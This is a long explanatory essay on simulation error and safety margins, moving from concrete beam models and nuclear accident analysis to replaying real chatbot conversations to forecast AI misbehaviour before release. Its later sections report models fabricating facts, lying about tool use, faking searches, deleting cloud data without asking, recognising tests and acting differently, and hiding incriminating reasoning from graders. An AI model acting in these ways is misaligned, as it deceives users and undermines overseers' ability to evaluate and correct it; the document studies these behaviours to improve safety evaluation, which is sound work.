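The convention gives too small an exponent when the model is the larger source of error. If the model's scatter is twice that of the materials, the exponent should be 1.79 times *β* times the materials' scatter, but the convention gives only 1.44. This could easily happen with shear in members without stirrups, where Sykora and colleagues put the scatter of the European design formula at about 20 per cent.

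By itself, the factor of 1.16 leaves a chance of about 1 in 15 that the real strength is below the reduced prediction. The factors for materials and loads have to provide the rest of the safety margin.

### Which errors go into the formula

A safety margin depends on the comparison used to set it. In the eight blind predictions by Cervenka and colleagues, the scatter was about 0.26 rather than 0.081, which raises the factor given by the same formula to about 1.5. Two of the eight overestimated the strength by more than 16 per cent, so a factor of 1.16 would not have covered them. Even 1.5 would not have covered the TU Delft beam, whose strength Cervenka and colleagues overestimated by 69 per cent after leaving out the weak joint. Most of the estimates of scatter that Sykora and colleagues collected for finite-element models come from one review that excluded gross human errors, so margins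 based on them do not allow for mistakes such as leaving out a joint.

The laboratory can also make a model look worse than it is. Gino et al., in *Model uncertainty in non-linear numerical analyses of slender reinforced concrete members*, point out that part of the observed scatter comes from the tests themselves, for example from a load applied slightly off centre. They remove it by subtracting squares:

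*V*(model) = √[*V*(observed)² − *V*(test)²]

They cite a test error of 5 to 15 per cent. Removing a test error of even 5 per cent would lower ATENA's scatter from 8.1 to 6.4 per cent and its factor from 1.16 to 1.13. With 10 per cent, the number under the square root would be negative, so either the tests must have been more precise than that or the fit must be partly due to tuning.

The safety factor a simulation needs also depends on the software and its modelling assumptions. In *Assessment of the Partial Safety Factor Related to Resistance Model Uncertainties*, Castaldo, Gino and colleagues (2020) ran 189 simulations of walls, deep beams and panels, using three programs and three assumptions about how cracked concrete behaves in tension. The mean ratio ranged from 0.84 to 1.07 across the nine combinations. They proposed a single factor of 1.15 for all nine, but with their *α* of 0.32,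 the least safe combination needs 1.33 and the safest only 1.04.

Their factor may also be too low on average. It is based on a combined mean of 1.01, which they calculated by updating the results of each combination with those of the other eight. The plain average of the nine means is 0.95, which would give a factor of 1.22.

### Two routes in nuclear safety analysis

Nuclear engineers have to show that a reactor would stay within certain limits in an accident, such as a maximum fuel temperature. They can't test this by causing accidents in real reactors, so they simulate them, and they have two ways of leaving a safety margin.

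In the pessimistic approach, the analyst gives every important input an unfavourable value, such as more heat from the fuel and less cooling water than expected, and checks whether the result still meets the limit. Testing a chatbot on prompts written to provoke misbehaviour is similar. The approach needs few runs and is easy for a regulator to follow, but the analyst can't say how unlikely the calculated accident is. Suppose five independent inputs add equally to the temperature, and the analyst sets each at a value exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. The result lies 3.7 standard deviations above the average, a level that the real temperature would exceed in about one in 8,500 accidents. With ten inputs, it would be about one in 10 million.

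In the *best-estimate* approach, the analyst runs the most realistic model available many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty, and the analyst compares a high value from that spread with the limit.

Reactor simulations can be slow, so analysts want to know how few runs will do. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought a solution into the field in the early 1990s. It is a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks, and it follows from a short argument:

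1. There is some temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs stay below. Nobody knows what it is.
2. A single random run stays below it with a probability of 0.95.
3. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them stay below it with a probability of 0.95ⁿ.
4. The highest of the *n* runs therefore reaches or exceeds it with a probability of 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The probability that the highest result bounds at least 95 per cent of possible results is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.952 for 59 runs and just under 0.95 for 58, so 59 is the fewest runs that give 95 per cent confidence in the bound. This number does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain, and the argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof that only limits read off from the sorted results avoid such an assumption.

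The drawback is that the limit depends on chance. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 900 °C and a standard deviation of 50 °C, 95 per cent of runs stay below 982 °C. The highest of 59 runs is typically about 1,013 °C, and in nine analyses out of ten it lies between 982 and 1,057 °C. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method for often giving limits that are more extreme than necessary.

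Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, consider it a weakness that repeating the analysis can give a higher limit. With two independent sets of 59 runs, the second set gives the higher limit half the time. The 95 per cent confidence still holds, but analysts are tempted to try again. Someone who runs five sets and reports the lowest limit has a 22 per cent chance of reporting one that is too low, compared with 5 per cent for a single set. Analysts should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, as entrants in a blind contest fix their predictions.

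Taking the second-highest result of 93 runs gives the same confidence and a steadier limit. Bounding two outputs at once, such as a temperature and a pressure, also takes 93 runs. Pál and Makai prefer a sign test, which counts how many runs stay within the permitted limit.

Bounding 95 per cent of results may not be enough. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) uses a test problem in which a device breaks its safety limit in 1 per cent of its possible states. A set of 59 random runs has a 55 per cent chance of missing all of these states. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one requires 299 runs.

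### What Wilks's formula leaves out

The formula describes possible runs of the model, which may differ from what would happen in a real reactor. Above all, it doesn't cover model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best parameter values. All 59 runs use the same equations, so any mechanism missing from those equations is missing from every run.

The plastic ruler shows that a cautious limit can still be far too high if the model is wrong. The model that leaves out bending predicts a strength of 3,600 newtons, give or take 11 per cent. For a strength, the analyst takes the lowest of the 59 runs, which would typically be about 2,700 newtons, but the real ruler buckles at 6.6 newtons. The formula gives a valid cautious limit for the model's predictions, but it can't correct for the missing bending. More runs wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the wrong distribution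 more precisely.

The formula also depends on the input ranges being correct. If the analyst makes them too narrow, or treats two inputs as independent when they tend to go wrong together, the limit may be too low. It does not measure how bad the remaining 5 per cent of results are.

An allowance for discrepancy based on the model's errors in past experiments helps only if the mechanisms that controlled those experiments would also control the accident.

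### Hidden margins

Engineers often add margins in several places, and then nobody knows the total. Xu and colleagues describe how this happened with shear in the American concrete code. The code sets its basic formula near the lower edge of a large collection of test results, about 65 per cent below the average. A typical beam was therefore nearly three times as strong as the formula predicted, before any official safety factor was applied. The code also multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.2 or 1.4, although estimates of concrete's weight are rarely wrong by more than 3 per cent.

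Xu and colleagues estimate that the real safety factor for shear, the failure load divided by the design load, ranges from 1.7 to 8. Before the code added a term for size in 2019, the factor went as low as about 1.3. Beams at the upper end waste cement, whose production emits a lot of carbon dioxide. Engineers also can't use the formula to calculate the probability of failure, because it follows the edge of the data instead of the average.

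Hidden margins sometimes protect against unforeseen mistakes. A total factor of 1.7 would just have covered the error in the TU Delft beam. But engineers can't count on a margin whose size they don't know, and a better model can remove it unnoticed. A standard reference for buckling columns assumes that the real strength is on average 1.4 times the prediction, with a scatter of 25 per cent. Gino et al. explain that the older models behind this figure ignored some effects that strengthen a column. When they simulated 40 columns with newer models, the mean was mostly between 1.0 and 1.1. With the old mean and an *α* of 0.32, the formula gives a factor of 0.97, so an engineer would raise the predicted strength slightly. With a mean of 1.05 and the same scatter, the factor is 1.29.

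Software can contain hidden margins too. One setting in ATENA controls how stiffly cracked concrete resists shear, and its default value of 20 is meant to be conservative. Cervenka and colleagues had to raise it to 100 to match the giant beam at Berkeley. But with the default, they overestimated the strength of the beam with steel fibres by 30 per cent.

### When pessimistic inputs give optimistic results

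Choosing an unfavourable value for an input is straightforward only if the outcome always gets worse in the same direction. Suppose a radioactive substance leaks at a steady rate into groundwater that flows to a well. Faster water gives the substance less time to decay, but it also dilutes it more. If *Q* is the flow, *m* the rate of leakage, *W* the volume of water between the leak and the well, and *λ* the rate of decay, the concentration in the well is

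*C* = (*m* / *Q*) · exp(−*λW* / *Q*)

The concentration is highest when *Q* = *λW*. For a substance with a half-life of 30 years, the water then takes about 43 years to reach the well. With a travel time of 11 years, the concentration is about half as high, and with 173 years, it is a fifth as high. An analyst who tried only the fastest and slowest plausible flows would miss the worst case between them.

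Simulations of concrete structures have a similar problem. Tur and Nadolski (2024), in *Formats of the Method of Reliability Factors in the Design of Reinforced Concrete Structures*, criticise running nonlinear simulations with material strengths so low that only about 1 in 1,000 samples would be weaker. If a structure has several paths for the load, assuming such weak materials shifts forces in the model to parts that would not carry them in reality, and the model may fail in a way the real structure would not.

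They also object to a popular shortcut for estimating scatter. The engineer runs the model once with average strengths and once with strengths that only 5 per cent of samples fall below, then calculates

*V* = ln(*R*₁ / *R*₂) / 1.65

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two predicted strengths of the structure. This assumes that only 5 per cent of structures would be weaker than *R*₂. If steel and concrete contribute equally and vary independently, the true figure is about 1 per cent, because both materials are rarely so weak at once. In this case the shortcut exaggerates the scatter, which is safe, but in general nobody knows the right figure in advance.

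In a more dangerous case, Castaldo, Gino and Mancini simulated a T-shaped beam 30 times with randomly varied materials, and it failed sometimes by bending and sometimes by shear. Methods that need only one or two runs can't reveal such a switch. Castaldo and colleagues suggest two trial runs, one with average concrete and weak steel and the other with weak concrete and average steel. If the beam fails in different ways, they divide its strength by a further 1.15. That number comes from only five beams, but the trial runs take little computation and can show whether the beam is close to switching to a second failure mechanism.

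### A margin from the wrong range

A margin calculated from one set of conditions may be far too small in another, so the model's errors should at least show no trend across the range of use. Sykora and colleagues cite two studies that found such a trend for the European shear formula, with the ratio of observed to predicted strength falling as members became deeper. A single factor based on the average is then too large for shallow members and too small for deep ones. ATENA's factor has a better basis in this respect because the 33 tests covered members from 0.1 to 4 metres in size, according to Cervenka (2019) in *Model Uncertainties and Global Safety Formats for Reinforced Concrete Design*.

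The American formula failed this test badly. Its large apparent margin, 65 per cent below the average, was measured against a mixed collection of beams, most of them small. In the Toronto series, which used a slightly more detailed version of the formula, even the nine shallowest beams without stirrups had almost no margin, with an average ratio of 0.99. Their scatter was 0.11, so the formula for *γ*, with *α* = 0.4, would have given a safety factor of 1.19, but the 4-metre-thick slab strip needed about 2.6.

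## Forecasting AI misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

Like nuclear engineers, chatbot developers can choose between pessimistic and realistic inputs. Before a release, they usually test a model on prompts likely to provoke bad behaviour. These tests are good at finding failures but give little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter them. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a best-estimate alternative called *deployment simulation*, in which an unreleased model answers real messages people sent to its predecessor.

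### How the replay works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers prepare a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, which is a set of instructions for another language model that labels the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. They then freeze the graders and the forecasts.
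5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

For example, when GPT-5.4 answered messages that people had sent to GPT-5.2, the grader for hate flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000. The actual rate after release was higher than this forecast, at 39.0 per 100,000.

This simulation imitates less than most, because it runs the actual unreleased model on messages from real people. But those people were talking to the old model, which wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. The new model may also have different software or tools in the replay than it will have after release. The replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted, though simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments.

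Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They compared forecasts with outcomes for the last three. Of the 20 categories their graders covered, eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The data came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may not hold for those excluded uses.

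### Two rival forecasts

The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Such a test gives a failure rate on hard cases, which the team converted into a rate for ordinary use with

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

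where *x* is the failure rate on the test and *q* the rate in real use. They fitted *α* and *β* separately for each category, using the three earlier models. Two parameters fitted to three points make a fragile forecast. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 11.4. Beating this forecast therefore shows mainly that adversarial tests are a poor guide to frequency, which they were not designed to measure.

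Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes, both of which had favoured their own method. One made the Challenging Prompts forecasts look worse than they were, and the other was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

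| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than the previous rate | *p* | Better than Challenging Prompts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 March, before release** | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| **20 April, still blind** | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| **After the corrections** | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

*p* is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the method were no better than its rival. The March forecasts, the only ones made in time to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4, did not clearly beat either rival. The April forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts, but the corrections weakened that result. Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues do not count the final 0.047 as confirmation.

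### How the results fit together

The study's simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay at their previous level, which seems hard to reconcile with two other results. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 combinations of category and release. For large changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts.

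The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. With GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were nearly 150 times as common as remarks about being tested. A forecaster who knows roughly which categories are common will get a high correlation. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used as the forecast, and the median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

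The direction of change is a better test, because a forecast of no change can't predict it. The 13 cases are those where the real rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Only four come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties, because neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers about extremism. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing.

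A simulation can correctly predict whether a rate will rise or fall while getting the rate itself wrong, because the direction depends on comparing two simulated rates. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, like Proxy A's figures in the earlier example, but the simulation correctly predicted a rise. Multiplying the old real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one would have given a forecast of about 31, which is closer to the real rate than 25.1. The same correction improves the forecast for harassment but worsens those for sexual content and non-violent crime.

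The comparison with the previous rate used the log-likelihood score, in which common events count for more than rare ones. A few categories therefore decided it:

| Category (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fabricated facts** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **Concealed uncertainty** | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
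| **Harassment** | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| **Calculator hacking** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation gained most in the category of lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. It lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate rose. Without that one category, the total would have favoured the simulation, so the result is weak evidence either way.

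Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. But using the previous rate amounts to forecasting no change, so grouping categories by how much they changed guarantees that this forecast looks bad in the first group and good in the second. Nobody knows before a release which group a category will belong to. The simulation's practical advantage is that it can predict a change, which the previous rate cannot do.

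Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 erred on the unsafe side by being too low, including 8 of the 11 for harmful content and harm to vulnerable users. If every forecast had been multiplied by four, only the real rate of calculator hacking would have exceeded its forecast, though a margin based on one release may not suit the next.

### Where the errors came from

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. If *F* is the forecast, *R* the rate in this second replay and *O* the rate observed in real use, then

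*F* / *O* = (*F* / *R*) · (*R* / *O*)

The first ratio on the right compares two replays that use the same model and software but different conversations, so it isolates the error from using old conversations. The second compares a replay with real use, with conversations from the same release in both, so it isolates the error from an unrealistic test environment. The two errors can partly cancel, as mistakes seem to have done in the blast contest.

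With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold, so old conversations can explain only a small part of the 21-fold error, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated the replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT users. They have since removed this difference. Behaviour that depends on a browser is especially sensitive to how the browser works in the test.

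Most of the error in Hansen's middle climate scenario came from its inputs, the assumed emissions. In OpenAI's study, the largest errors came from the simulation itself. Developers can improve the simulation before a release, although they can't know exactly what future users will ask.

The rates of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week over a single model's life than they typically changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions rather than from users, but it still suggests that the most recent conversations would give better forecasts than the longer periods the team used.

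### Finding failures nobody was looking for

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a replay of that release and concluded that the audit would have found the behaviour in advance. This is encouraging, but it is a single case of a fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 1 in 35,000 real conversations. A failure that common should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of its appearing fewer than 10 times is about 0.5 per cent. Even with ten unknown kinds of failure, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5 per cent. The audit found none. But this calculation holds only if the audit always detects a failure that appears at least 10 times, and one known success isn't enough to establish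 that.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files, services and networks that have since changed. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the result of each command.

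They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Perfect simulations would fool it half the time, but the basic version did so only 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original run, so that it could return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
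- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

With all four, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5 per cent of the time. But a judge can overlook errors that affect behaviour, and here the judge and the simulating model were both GPT-5.4, so they may have missed the same errors. Better evidence is that when GPT-5.4's own coding tasks were replayed with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real data. The original run helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

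### Later forecasts

OpenAI has used the method for several later models but hasn't always been able to check the forecasts properly. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI later found that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed the simulation too much. Even if those changes improved the method, they made the forecasts much less useful because nobody could check them afterwards.

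OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives a median error of 1.5-fold for a replay of GPT-5.5's own ChatGPT conversations. This figure includes the environment error but not the error from outdated conversations. A separate replay of coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of use by OpenAI's staff then showed increases of similar size. This supports the forecast of relative change, though OpenAI doesn't report how close the match was.

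OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of test on 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models may have behaved differently because they detected the simulation.

### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, the simulation becomes less accurate. A model that behaves better when tested will make the forecast too optimistic. The forecast can also be too pessimistic if a model acts carelessly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

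Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for safety and, separately, for remarks about how it would be graded or monitored.

| | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | SWE-Bench (coding) |
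|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate copy calls it a test** | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reasoning mentions a safety test** | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| **Reasoning considers grading or monitoring** | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good score by a trick instead of doing the task. When asked, the model recognised almost every conventional test, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions, but recognition alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed. The figure of 26.8 per cent comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44 per cent. Eight of the 15 tests for scheming had a rate of zero.

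The replay looks much more like real use on all three measures. Models made slightly fewer remarks about testing in the replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of Williams and colleagues' work suggested that this may be because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and a chat replay without simulated tools has fewer such surprises.

Models sometimes suspect they are being tested in real use too, for instance when people give a chatbot homework questions or informally test what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which compares safety tests with the British AI Security Institute's own use of the coding agent Claude Code, therefore separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If people give the model the same tasks in real use, those tasks should cause suspicion there too,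 so it need not distort the result. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment can distort the result, because that environment is absent from real use.

Newer agents are more likely to notice that they are being tested. In the coding replay, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed any awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

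Because several models had produced the original traffic, OpenAI gives more weight to its judge, which mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time. The mix of models is a fair objection to using 0.76 per cent as the baseline. But the judge's error rate measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol can spot the simulation, not whether Astra behaves differently in it. A better test would compare Astra's reasoning in the replay with its reasoning in real coding work after release.

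Models' awareness of being tested is a bigger problem for conventional tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found very low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but, according to the news site Transformer, did not consider them substantial evidence about its alignment because the model so often suspected a test. Researchers are also trying to make invented tests more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) generate several versions of each step in a test, ask a copy of the tested model how to make them more convincing and continue with the most realistic one. They also run coding tests inside software that imitates a real coding agent. They found that this compared favourably with using the same computing power to run more tests.

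### A version with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to publication. The researchers had newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private data.

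Forecasts based on WildChat for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When Sheahan and Carroll included two older models, 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The forecasts can therefore be used to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but are often too imprecise to show that a rate has doubled. They were right about which of two models would do better in a given category 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

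Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar failures from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because judging it requires knowing where the model was uncertain.

WildChat was much worse at predicting failures connected with tools and longer tasks. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting. For the six categories most relevant to agents, Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6-fold for a group of eight categories that includes all six. It may come from unsmoothed rates, where a few counts near zero can produce very large ratios. Errors for these categories were also significantly larger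 on a measure that allows for rare counts, so the weakness is well supported.

Sheahan and Carroll also applied the method to 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained any misbehaviour. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial safety tests, the two methods gave almost the same ranking (*ρ* = 0.97). They suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty, more than a tendency towards serious misbehaviour. The agreement doesn't validate either method, because the comparison includes no outcomes from real use. GPT-5.4 was also judging models from its own developer, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

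### What a replay can miss

A replay can find only failures that occur often enough to appear in the sample. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure five times rarer, at 1 in a million messages, would still occur on average 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million messages a day.

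One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If they make up 1 per cent of real traffic but half the sample, each failure among them counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. This works only if someone can tell beforehand which conversations are risky. Williams and colleagues recommend keeping adversarial tests for rare dangers, since these deliberately create situations that ordinary users rarely create.

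Replaying old conversations can also miss misbehaviour that depends on new abilities. People rarely ask a model to do what it can't do, so old conversations contain few of the requests that people will make of a much more capable successor. The three forecasts covered modest steps within one series of models and, like tests on shallow beams, can't show what happens far outside that range.

Serious failures may also develop over many steps. In an account of incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content. It also argues that safeguards should be designed to assess where a whole sequence of actions is leading. The company built new tests from the incidents and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. Anthropic likewise recreated behaviour from real cybersecurity incidents in simulations,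 and Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, did unusually badly on tests of that behaviour. Both are useful checks on a simulation, but they came after the harm that a forecast should have predicted.

The comparison after release can also hide grading errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader misses half of all lies, both rates are half what they should be, and the forecast can still match the outcome. The study therefore shows how well a replay predicts the number of flags, which may differ from the number of actual failures. For many kinds of dishonesty, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning. That evidence may become less reliable, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts.

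OpenAI also supplied the models, the conversations, the graders and the final comparison. Its researchers registered their forecasts, reported the test that failed and corrected a mistake that had favoured them, which makes the results more credible. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan had earlier proposed a way for a regulator to test a developer's forecasts. The regulator would describe a new set of tests, stop the developer from running them in advance and compare the developer's predictions with the results. A developer that did little better than guessing might have to test its model further before release. Chan notes that underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, but that punishing only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate every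 risk. To address this, Chan suggests judging the developer's reasoning as well as the numbers, or penalising developers whose forecasts are consistently too high.

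## Language models standing in for users and people

Replaying a real conversation tests only a single reply, so to test an AI agent over a whole conversation, developers usually have a second language model play the user. Social scientists have also begun to use language models as survey respondents and as members of simulated societies.

### A test with a simulated customer

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each runs in four steps:

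1. The language model that plays the customer receives written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat for particular other models, and will exchange only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available.
2. The agent, another language model, receives the company's rules and a set of tools for looking up and changing orders in a database. It doesn't see the customer's instructions.
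3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent passes only if both are right.

The simulated customer can distort the result. It may be too cooperative and tolerate mistakes that would make a person complain or give up. It may write long, polite messages where people type fragments. It may have more information than a real customer would, or give every detail at once, so the agent never has to ask. If it also rates the agent, its ratings may be too high.

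### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o passed 67.0 per cent of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the agent and the simulated customer together could easily mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

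The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. To get tasks of varied difficulty, they ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. The success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50 per cent in simulation. It was 45.2 per cent with American participants.

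This small difference hides larger errors that partly cancel. With *h* for the success rate with people at a given level of difficulty, *s* for the rate with simulated customers and *w* for the level's share of the conversations, Seshadri and colleagues calculate

average gap = Σ *w* · |*h* − *s*|

They call this average gap the expected calibration error, though "calibration" here does not mean tuning a model. For American participants it was 15.1 points. With people, the agent passed 30.8 per cent of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had never passed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs.

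The error on the hardest tasks comes partly from how the team chose them. An agent that passes a task 30 per cent of the time will fail all five runs about once in six attempts, so some tasks at the bottom level were probably easier than they looked. Chance can't explain the error at the 60 per cent level in the same way. The agent passed about 68 per cent of all retail tasks in simulation, so chance in the selection would tend to push the later rate up slightly towards that average, but the rate fell by 21 points. However, each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can shift the result a lot.

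The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among Americans, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| Participants | Success rate with people | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **US, Standard American English** | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| **US, African American Vernacular English** | 39.4% | 20.3 |
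| **India, aged 18–34** | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| **Kenya, aged 18–34** | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| **Nigeria, aged 18–34** | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it was largest among people over 55 (52.1 against 33.4 per cent). The simulation forecasts 50 per cent for everyone, so it must be wrong about any group the agent serves worse. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group of young participants, even a perfect simulation would show an average gap of around 5 points by chance, so small differences in the last column mean little.

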